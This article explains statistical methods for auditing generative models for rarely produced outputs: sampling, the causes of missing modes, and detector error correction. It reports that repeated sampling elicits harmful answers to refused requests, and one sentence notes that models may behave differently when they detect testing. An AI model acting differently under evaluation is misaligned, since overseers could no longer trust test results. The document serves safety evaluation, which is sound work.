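# Auditing Generative Models for Rarely Produced Outputs by Sampling

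## What an audit of a model's outputs sets out to learn

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, pictures or other material. Its output depends partly on chance, so the same prompt (the request a user sends) will often produce different results when sent twice. A chatbot's reply or an image generator's picture is therefore one draw from a huge set of possible outputs, some far more probable than others. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all its possible outputs for a given prompt and settings.

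An auditor usually learns about the distribution of a model's outputs by drawing outputs, sorting them into kinds and counting each kind. Common kinds appear quickly, but an evaluation of ordinary size will probably contain no examples of the rare ones. When the count for a kind is zero, the auditor can't tell whether the model produces it once in fifty thousand draws or never.

### Output distributions for text and for pictures

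A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A random draw then picks the next token, the token joins the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a finished text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write it this way for a prompt $c$ and a response $x$ of $T$ tokens:

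$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c,\, x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x_{1:t-1}$ stands for the tokens already written. A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.081. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 in $10^{20}$.

So practically every long text is wildly improbable, including the perfectly ordinary ones, and asking how rare one particular text is gets an auditor nowhere. The useful unit is a mode: a kind of output that the auditor treats as one thing, such as a topic, an answer or a behaviour. (Statisticians often use the word for the single most probable value, which is a different idea.) The probability of a mode $A$ is the sum over all the texts that belong to it:

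$$P(A \mid c) = \sum_{x \in A} p(x \mid c)$$

The elicitation probability is the chance that one output sampled for a fixed prompt falls in the mode. A detector, which can be a human reader, a rule or a second model, decides which texts belong to the mode. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that labels each output as harmful or not. Liu and colleagues use a numerical score and count every response at or above a chosen threshold. Nobody can directly sum the probabilities of all the texts in the mode, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ different texts of 200 tokens. The share of sampled outputs that fall in the mode approximates this sum, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

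Unlike text generators, most image generators start from an array of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a picture in one pass or many small steps, guided by the prompt. They also have an output distribution, but the probability of a given picture is usually unavailable, because computing it would mean accounting for all the noise that could have led to that picture. An auditor can still count pictures, but methods that need the probability of a given output become unusable or computationally demanding. Some image generators do build pictures token by token, and anyone with access to their token probabilities can use the product rule to calculate the probability of a picture.

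The output distribution also depends on the sampling settings, which control how the program turns a model's scores into outputs. One setting is temperature, the number by which the program divides all the scores before converting them into probabilities. If a step has only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, the less probable token falls to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 9% at 2. Truncation keeps the most probable tokens and sets the probability of the rest to exactly zero. Image generators have other settings, such as guidance strength, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt.

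The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Converting scores to probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so without truncation the support of a language model in principle contains every text that its vocabulary can spell. Truncation removes some of these texts from the support, so a claim that a model never produces something is incomplete without the sampling settings.

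### Which prompt arrives and which output comes back

Two separate accidents decide whether a rare output reaches a user: which prompt arrives, and which output the model happens to produce for it. If $D(c)$ is the share of all traffic that consists of prompt $c$, the overall rate of a mode is

$$P(A) = \sum_{c} D(c)\, P(A \mid c)$$

The same overall rate can come from very different distributions of risk across prompts. If the rate is one in a million, the risk might be spread evenly, with every prompt having a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, or concentrated, with one prompt in a million producing it every time and the rest never. An auditor who sent one ordinary prompt ten million times would see about ten cases if the risk were spread evenly, and almost certainly none if it were concentrated. Sending the same prompt again would help a user who got the output only if the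 risk were spread evenly.

Safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompts and taken one or a few outputs for each. Angell and colleagues tested what this misses by sending five open, safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for chatbots' refusals, with no added tricks to get round the models' training. For each request, they took one greedy answer, in which every token is the model's most probable one, and then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

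The jump has more than one cause, since the settings changed along with the number of draws. Errors by the judge could also explain part of it. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for about 63% of the requests. But the same judge scored all five models, and if it errs equally often on each, Olmo's 17.9% limits its false-alarm rate to about one in 50,000. On that assumption, false alarms cannot explain most of Llama's figure. Many requests that looked safe on one answer really had a small chance of producing a harmful one.

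*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the reverse arrangement, which it adopts from work by Wu and Hilton. Prompts are drawn at random from a specified distribution, and the model always picks its top-scoring token, so the prompt fully determines the output. The event is that the model outputs one particular token. Its probability is the share of prompts that lead to that token, and the probabilities studied range from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

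A probability measured on a fixed prompt cannot be substituted for one measured across varied prompts. In real use, both the prompt and the model's response to it vary. Even a fixed-prompt probability may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### A toy model and four questions

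A hypothetical model receives one fixed prompt, a request for a short story about an animal. It writes about a dog 90% of the time, a cat 9%, a horse 0.9%, an otter 0.09% and a newt 0.01%. These five modes are the only ones it has. An auditor who does not know the percentages draws 1,000 stories.

| Mode | Probability | Expected count in 1,000 samples | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
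| Dog | 90% | 900 | practically zero |
| Cat | 9% | 90 | practically zero |
| Horse | 0.9% | 9 | about 0.01% |
| Otter | 0.09% | 0.9 | about 41% |
| Newt | 0.01% | 0.1 | about 90% |

The last column comes from $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss a mode of probability $p$. The otter and the newt are rare modes at this sample size. The chance that both are missing from the sample is about 37%, and only about one sample in eighteen contains all five animals. How the auditor should handle this depends on what he or she wants to know.

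An auditor may want to know whether a mode ever occurs. A single newt story shows that the model writes about newts, provided the detector has not made a mistake. Finding none in a thousand stories is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because nine in ten samples of that size contain no newt even though the model does write about them. For a language model without truncation, the literal answer is nearly always yes, so in practice the auditor is asking whether anyone can find an example with reasonable effort. This requires a deliberate search, with altered prompts or an altered model, and a successful search does not by itself show how often the output would appear unprompted.

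Estimating how often a mode occurs requires seeing it repeatedly. The simplest method is to draw independent outputs from the unaltered model and calculate the fraction that belong to the mode. This works well for common modes such as dogs and cats, but not for rare ones such as newts. With 1,000 samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1%, so for newts it is either zero or at least ten times too high. Confidence limits show this uncertainty, but a better estimate requires many more samples, or samples from a distribution that produces newts more often, with a correction for the oversampling.

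An auditor with no particular mode in mind may also want to know the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the sample. If the 1,000 stories contain only dogs, cats and horses, the missing mass is 0.1%. The average over many samples of 1,000 stories is about 0.046%. These calculations use the model's true percentages, which an auditor doesn't know, so statisticians instead estimate the missing mass from the pattern of rare sightings in the sample. The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen stories but doesn't show that they are about otters.

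The remaining question is what the model's outputs lack compared with some reference. Suppose a tenth of the animal stories in a library are about elephants, but the toy model never writes one. Studying the model's outputs alone would not reveal this, and neither would estimating the missing mass, because an output with zero probability adds nothing to it. The auditor needs a reference collection, which is a set of real or otherwise trusted examples that shows which modes ought to be present, and a way to score coverage, the degree to which the model's outputs reach those modes. The result depends on the collection, since a library without elephant stories would not have revealed the gap.

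### Rare behaviour at the scale of daily use

An output with an average probability of one in a million has a 0.1% chance of appearing in an evaluation of 1,000 samples, but it can appear often once a model is widely used. In 2025 OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. At that volume, such an output would appear about 2,500 times a day.

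There are newer counts, but they aren't good. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*, citing the company, put daily messages above 3 billion when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. In September 2026, Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), relaying the New York Post, still gave about 3 billion. That number is probably out of date, because weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by November 2026, as OpenAI's Adam Fry told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*. If messages had grown in step with users, there would now be about 5 billion a day, and the one-in-a-million output would occur about 5,000 times a day. These estimates may well be too high, because some 200 million of those users had arrived within two months, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

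The multiplication gives an expected count, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one occurrence. Angell and colleagues treat the two as roughly equal, both at 1, for a million queries a day with a probability of one in a million each. The expected count is 1, but the chance of at least one case on a given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. The two quantities nearly agree only when the expected count is well below 1. At an expected 2,500 a day, the distinction stops mattering because a day without a single case is virtually impossible.

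The one-in-a-million rate also has to be an average over the prompts people actually send. Multiplying the rate for one fixed prompt by all of ChatGPT's traffic gives a number without much meaning, and estimating the average over real traffic from a set of test prompts is a separate forecasting problem.

### When the fault is an absence

Sometimes a model should produce its rare outputs more often. In that case, each output can be harmless even though the collection as a whole is flawed. Fry acknowledged a mild case in the same interview when he agreed with the complaint that restaurant signs made with ChatGPT look too uniform. A customer who orders one sign has no reason to object, because the sameness is visible only to someone who sees many. By Fry's count, ChatGPT produces 1.5 billion images a week, so many people will see enough of them to notice.

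The absence of a group of people is more serious. Suppose one nurse in ten in some country is a man, but an image model asked for a portrait of a nurse shows a man only once in 10,000 pictures. A sample of 1,000 portraits would most likely include no men, whereas a model that matched the real proportion would show about 100.

Detecting the shortfall takes few samples. If the model matched the country's rate of one man in ten, 30 portraits would contain no man only about 4% of the time, and 100 portraits almost never, so 100 portraits of women are strong evidence that the model falls short. Telling a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000 takes several thousand portraits. A sample of 5,000 would contain no man about 61% of the time at the lower rate and less than 1% of the time at the higher. An auditor who didn't think to count men would miss the problem however many portraits they sampled.

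## Why some kinds of output are rare or absent

An image model that almost never shows a male nurse may have had few pictures of them to learn from. It may also have had plenty, and a later stage of training or the user's settings could be suppressing them. The auditor sees almost only women in either case, but changing the settings would bring back male nurses only if the settings were suppressing them. The causes are easiest to follow in the order in which developers build a model and people use it.

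### Scarce examples in the training data

Natural language has a small number of very common expressions and an enormous number of rare ones, which together make up much of what people write. Measuring how well a model learns the rare ones is awkward, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by making an artificial language. They trained GPT-2, an early language model design from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the resulting output distribution as the language, so they could compute the exact probability of every sentence in it. They then trained new models on a million sentences drawn from this language and scored 500,000 fresh ones:

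$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

Here $p_L$ is the true probability and $p_M$ the new model's. A negative error means that the model makes the sentence too improbable.

The models underestimated the probability of most sentences, and the underestimates were larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is expected, because any model that fails to match a distribution exactly will, on average, give too low a log probability to sentences drawn from it. The larger errors on rare sentences are therefore the more informative result. On the training sentences, the error of a medium-sized GPT-2 fell to about zero within roughly five passes through the data, however rare the sentence. On sentences it had not been trained on, the error never fell to about zero, and it remained larger for rare sentences than for common ones.

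Increasing the training data to 30 million sentences reduced the errors, but they eventually levelled off. The lost probability hadn't gone to the common sentences, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the model gave too much probability to test sentences they had garbled step by step by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens.

These models were small by present standards, and the sizes of their errors probably don't carry over to current ones, but later work on factual knowledge shows a similar pattern. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points (cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026). Larger models still do much worse on rare facts than on common ones, according to studies cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs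 to Their Training Data* (2026). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) traces the losses to both training and later use. One mechanism is dilution, in which an example that appears once adjusts the model once, while thousands of common examples pull its parameters in other directions.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why more data brings such slow progress. If the frequency of the $k$-th most common item falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, the share of a training set of $m$ items taken up by items that occur exactly once shrinks roughly as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. Ten times more data cuts that share by a little over half if $\alpha$ is 1.5, but by only about a fifth if $\alpha$ is 1.1. A larger training set repeats some items that had occurred only once, but it also adds new items that occur once.

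*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) measures this more directly in language models that write graphs, such as molecular structures, as text. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, the models' ranking of common patterns by frequency correlated at 0.91 with the ranking in the training data, compared with 0.42 for rare patterns. Across the datasets, 13% to 22% of rare patterns never appeared in the generated graphs, compared with at most 0.8% of other patterns. The paper calls this complete omission, but the missing patterns may have been too rare to appear in a finite set of graphs.

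### Training objectives that tolerate a missing mode

Training adjusts a model to reduce a numerical penalty, and some penalties barely react to a missing mode. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. With $d$ for the data and $m$ for the model, the forward and reverse versions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,m)=\sum_x d(x)\log\frac{d(x)}{m(x)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,d)=\sum_x m(x)\log\frac{m(x)}{d(x)}$$

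Suppose the data contain two modes, a common one at 99% and a rare one at 1%. The table gives both penalties for models that produce the rare mode less and less often.

| Model's rate for the rare mode | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 0.0100 |
| Zero | infinite | 0.0101 |

Forward KL divergence weights each term by the data's probability, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one output that the data contain. Reverse KL divergence weights each term by the model's probability, so a mode that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum. If the data have two modes and the model drops one, the only penalty is for producing the other slightly too often.

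Language models learn by raising the probability of the next token in real text, which amounts to minimising the forward divergence. This rules out a probability of zero for anything in the training data, but the penalty for a probability that is merely too low is small. Making the rare mode ten thousand times too rare adds only 0.08. The penalty for producing nonsense is also small. A model that gives 1% of its probability to gibberish and otherwise matches the data has a forward penalty of about 0.01, which fits the excess probability that LeBrun and colleagues found on garbled sentences.

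Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the late 2010s, train a generator using scores from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a generator can get near-perfect scores with very limited variety. If the discriminator has $n$ parameters and gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, a generator that can produce only about $n \log n/\varepsilon^2$ different pictures can bring the average scores of real and generated pictures within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

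The proof uses a generator that produces only that many pictures, all drawn at random from the real distribution. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large random sample is close to the average over all real pictures. Networks with $n$ parameters come in a limited number of meaningfully different versions, and a sample of this size is large enough for the two averages to be close for all of them at once. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 1.4 billion pictures, ignoring a constant factor, which is far fewer than the number of possible photographs of human faces. None of the generator's pictures has to be a copy of a training picture, so a check for memorised images would not reveal how limited its output is.

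A generator can also drop a mode simply because it is rare, and a larger discriminator doesn't solve this. If the generator drops a mode that makes up 1% of the data but otherwise matches the data, any discriminator's average score changes by at most 0.01.

This shows what GAN training allows, but a real GAN might still be diverse. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for near-duplicate pictures in batches from several GANs and concluded that their variety was low. In a test they call crude, variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory would suggest.

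### Smooth maps from noise to pictures

GANs and other one-pass generators are also limited by how they turn noise into pictures. They use a continuous function, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the picture, and the noise comes from a single connected region. If the real pictures fall into separate groups, such as cats and cars, some noise values between those that produce cats and those that produce cars must produce pictures that are neither.

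A steeper function makes this region between the modes smaller, but it also makes training unstable. For a given steepness and distance between the modes, the mismatch between generated and real pictures cannot fall below a provable minimum.

A one-dimensional example shows roughly how common hybrids, the outputs that fall between two modes, can be. Suppose the noise is one number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the modes are 10 units apart, and the output changes by at most 100 units per unit of noise. Crossing from one mode to the other then takes up 0.1 units of noise. If the modes are equally common, the crossing lies at the peak of the bell curve and about 4% of outputs are hybrids. If one mode has a probability of about 1%, the crossing lies in the tail and about 0.27% of outputs are hybrids. That is still about one hybrid for every four genuine examples of the rare mode,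 so the auditor's count depends on how the detector classifies hybrids.

Diffusion models, which build a picture in many small steps, can avoid the problem by adding fresh noise at each step. Some of their samplers draw noise only at the start, so the whole process is again one continuous function, though its many steps can make that function very steep. Language models avoid the problem because each choice of token is discontinuous.

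### Preference training

After the first round of training, developers usually tune a model on scores for its outputs. The scores may come from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. To keep the tuned model $q$ close to the original $p$, developers subtract a penalty from the average score: the reverse KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ multiplied by a strength $\beta$. If $r(x)$ is the score of output $x$, the best possible tuned model is

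$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For two modes $A$ and $B$ whose outputs all score $r_A$ and $r_B$, it follows that

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If a mode makes up 1% of the original model's outputs and scores 1 point lower than the rest, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ divides its odds of 1 to 99 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its probability falls to about 5 in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about ten examples before tuning, but afterwards an auditor would need about two million outputs to expect one. At $\beta = 1$, the same difference in score would leave the mode at about 0.37%, so the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$, which users never see. The lower score need not reflect lower quality, since raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding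 text (typicality bias).

Researchers draw seemingly opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a generator shrinks to a few modes, because the optimum gives a positive probability to everything the original model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make collapse the target of training. Both papers are right about the mathematics. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which the 2026 version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper cites as a weak penalty, the mode in the example would have a probability above zero but below one in $10^{400}$. No auditor will ever see that mode in a sample, so GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion is more useful for auditing.

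They also point out that when two outputs score the same, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem often do, the exponential factor is 1 and the tuned model keeps the original ratio between their probabilities. If one correct answer was a thousand times rarer than another before training, it is still a thousand times rarer at the optimum, however weak the penalty.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. Models trained on checkable answers often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) addresses this side effect, describing the reverse KL divergence as mode-seeking and recommending that alternatives be tried. GX-Chen and colleagues found that switching from reverse to forward KL isn't enough by itself, and that coverage depends more on the strength of the penalty and the scale of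 the scores. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising the average score, and finds that the KL penalty only works against it. The paper proposes dividing each score by the outcome's current probability, which makes rare successes worth more.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus to good outputs that the original model seldom produced. By the formula, two modes become equally common if the rarer one, A, scores $\beta \log(p(B)/p(A))$ higher than the more common one, B. The bonus would be about 0.9 points for the toy model's newts at 0.01% and dogs at 90%, with $\beta = 0.1$.

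### Temperature, truncation and guidance

Settings can make a mode rare even if training left it common. With a temperature of $T$, the probability of token $i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares every token's probability and rescales the results, so a token with a 0.1% probability and only one alternative falls to about one in a million.

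The formula applies to tokens, so its effect on a mode depends on how the mode's probability is divided among tokens. Suppose an answer can begin with one token that has a probability of 50% or with any of 1,000 others at 0.05% each, and the auditor counts all answers that begin with one of those 1,000 as a single mode. At a temperature of 1, the mode accounts for half of all answers. At 0.5, it accounts for about one in a thousand. A low temperature can therefore make a mode rare even if it is common at a temperature of 1, when its probability is spread over many wordings.

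Truncation goes further by setting the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches a chosen share $p$. If the toy model chooses its animal with a single token, then at $p = 0.95$ only the dog and the cat remain, since they have 99% of the probability between them. Horses, otters and newts can't be chosen at that step, however many samples are drawn at the same setting. The model might still reach a newt by another path, for instance by starting with "a small amphibian", so removing a token does not always remove the mode.

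Guidance in image models exaggerates the prompt's effect. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program multiplies the difference between them by $w$. In the idealised version, the probability of a picture $x$ for prompt $c$ is then proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ goes with $c$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the model's ordinary output distribution.

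Suppose an image model asked for a nurse shows a woman nine times out of ten at guidance weight $w = 1$, and a picture of a woman in scrubs is three times as likely to go with the word "nurse" as a picture of a man in scrubs. Raising $w$ to 5 multiplies the odds of a woman by $3^4$, or 81, so men fall from one picture in 10 to about one in 730. Real samplers follow the idealised formula only roughly, but stronger guidance tends to favour the most typical pictures.

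### Training on generated data

Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which passes on any gaps in those outputs. Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 how repeated training of this kind loses rare patterns, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* lists this loss as a long-tail problem.

Chance alone can eliminate rare modes when models train on other models' outputs. Suppose each model in a chain trains on 1,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces their frequencies perfectly. A mode that starts at 0.1% will be missing from the first training set in 37% of such chains, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. It will have disappeared from about 73% of chains after five rounds and about 84% after ten. Where it survives, it has usually become more common, so its average frequency across all chains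 is still 0.1%. A mode that starts at 9% will almost never disappear within ten rounds.

Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the loss. If the older model generates at a temperature of 0.5, a token at 0.1% can drop to one in a million in a single round, and this happens in every chain. But if each new training set keeps all the original human-made examples and adds the generated ones, the rare mode can lose share but cannot disappear from the data. The danger is therefore greatest when generated data replace the originals. Generated text in a training set does not by itself mean that the tail has been lost.

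### Inputs the auditor never supplies

A kind of output can also be common under one condition and absent under all others. The condition might be the language of the request, a long conversation beforehand, an attached file or a particular phrase. Drawing more outputs from prompts that don't meet the condition will not reveal it. A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that someone is testing it.

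An audit can state which prompts its result covers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates how often severe behaviour occurs under an explicit probability distribution over prompts. On ten open models, its estimates agreed closely with those from plain sampling wherever both were available, though the paper does not claim accuracy for much rarer behaviour. The estimate's relevance depends on the chosen distribution, because a prompt assigned zero probability contributes nothing to the estimate, however the model responds to it.

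### Telling the causes apart

Changing the sampling settings is usually the easiest check, so it is a sensible first step. Asking for the mode by name is nearly as easy. If a model never produces a newt story unprompted but writes a good one on request, it has learned about newts, and a lack of examples isn't the cause. Comparing a tuned model with its original version reveals more about the effect of preference training, but it requires access to the original, which developers of closed models rarely give. More than one cause can be at work, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

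| Cause | Symptom in the samples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no examples in the training data | The mode is rare at every setting, and outputs are poor even on request | Search the training data for the mode |
| Objective that tolerates missing modes | Individual outputs are convincing but variety is low, although the data contain the mode | Train a different type of model on the same data and compare |
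| Continuous map from a single noise cloud | Hybrids appear between distinct kinds of picture | Move the noise gradually from one output to another and look for blends |
| Preference training | The mode is much rarer than before tuning, even at temperature 1 without truncation | Send the same prompts to the original model |
| Low temperature, truncation or strong guidance | Many rare modes thin out or vanish together | Sample again at temperature 1, without truncation, or with weaker guidance |
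| Training on generated data | Common modes look normal, while rare ones disappear from one model generation to the next | Compare successive models, and find out whether the original data stayed in the mix |
| Condition missing from the test prompts | The mode is absent under the test prompts but frequent under some other input | Vary the inputs instead of drawing more outputs from the same ones |

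## Deciding what to count and which prompts to sample

Two auditors can sample the same model and report very different rates for what they call the same mode. They may have defined it differently, used detectors of different quality, or sent different prompts. An auditor who fixes the definition, detector and prompts in writing before sampling can't adjust them afterwards to get a more pleasing result.

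### Where one mode ends and another begins

The definition should be clear enough that two people would sort the same outputs the same way. "Stories about newts" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether to count a story in which a newt appears in only one sentence, or a story about a salamander.

The strictest definition is an exact string, such as a particular phone number. A computer can apply it without error, but it misses every rewording. A definition by meaning catches rewordings, but it needs a human reader or a model as judge.

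An auditor with too many outputs to read can group them by embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor then has to choose how similar two outputs must be to count as one mode, and no single threshold suits every prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. It measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, on a scale where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The typical prompt scored about 0.72, and 30 of 50 prompts exceeded the earlier work's threshold of 0.7. Scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across prompts, so a threshold that separates ideas well for one prompt would merge them for another.

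Auditors can also score each answer and count those that reach a cut-off. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher rates. For flattery and invented facts, they required scores of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count.

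An auditor's conclusion can also depend on which feature they sort outputs by. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) collected 20 pieces from each of 20 models, which were free to write about anything. The models differed considerably in form (essay, fiction or poem) but tended to repeat the same abstract keywords.

The earlier toy model, which writes stories about dogs, cats, horses, otters and newts, shows how much it matters how finely we define what to count. Suppose each story also has one of ten equally likely settings, such as a farm or a city.

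| What counts as one mode | Modes the model has | Modes expected in 1,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal or amphibian | 2 | 1.1 |
| Animal | 5 | 3.7 |
| Animal and setting | 50 | 27 |
| Exact text | practically unlimited | about 1,000 |

When the auditor adds the setting to the definition of a mode, the number of modes missing from the sample rises from about one to 23, although the model and the stories are the same. A sensible definition is the coarsest one that still separates outputs the auditor would treat differently. Keeping the raw outputs lets someone else sort them again.

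Two readers can test the definition by labelling the same stories, but their overall agreement is a poor measure of whether it works. If each reader labels one story in 1,000 as a newt story, and they pick different ones, they agree on 99.8% of the stories without agreeing on a single newt story. The test therefore needs plenty of borderline cases, and the readers should measure their agreement only on the stories that at least one of them picked.

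The judge's criteria must also match what the auditor wants to count. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and labelled each answer by whether it repeated the planted claim. Human reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they did not repeat the claim. The reviewers found no clear false alarms. In 22 of the answers, the judge had flagged a different genuine error, as its instructions allowed.

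### False flags outnumber rare outputs

Suppose a mode has a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector catches 90% of the outputs that belong to it and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million outputs, the expected counts are:

| | In the mode | Outside the mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

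The observed rate is 1.09 in 1,000, almost eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged outputs are false positives. These errors are not apparent from the detector's overall accuracy, which is about 99.9%.

Many real judges are worse. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that take spoken input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly. At those error rates, the judge would raise about 1,400 false flags for every true one if the mode's true rate were 1 in 10,000, though it might do better on a different mix of responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that at an educational AI company, a false-positive rate of 1% was enough to swamp the real failures and overwhelm the analysts.

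### The Rogan–Gladen correction and its limits

If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the share of outputs flagged, $r$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of the mode that it catches) and $f$ its false-flag rate. Then

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in $r$ and $f$ as well as in $p$. They estimate $r$ and $f$ from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

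The correction is small when the mode is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. Its detector flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%.

The correction breaks down when false flags dominate, because it then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, $p$ is 1.09 per 1,000 and $f$ is 1.00. Overestimating $f$ by 10% gives a negative rate, which has to be set to zero, and underestimating it by 10% gives about twice the true rate. Estimating $f$ with a standard error of 10% requires people to label about 100,000 outputs outside the mode. Getting the standard error of the corrected rate down to a quarter of the rate itself would take about two million labels, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of outputs. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labeling about 160,000 randomly sampled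 outputs.

Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of human labels in general. Their formula implies that, for a rare mode, correcting a judge can beat direct reading only if the judge's false-flag rate is lower than the rate of the mode. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct reading, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Anyone who uses the correction for a rare mode should put most of the calibration effort into outputs outside the mode. In the example, their allocation rule gives about 92 outputs outside the mode for each one inside it.

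Testing the rate against a limit has the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the detector above, the test has to distinguish 1.09 flags per 1,000 outputs from the 1.00 that a model without the fault would produce.

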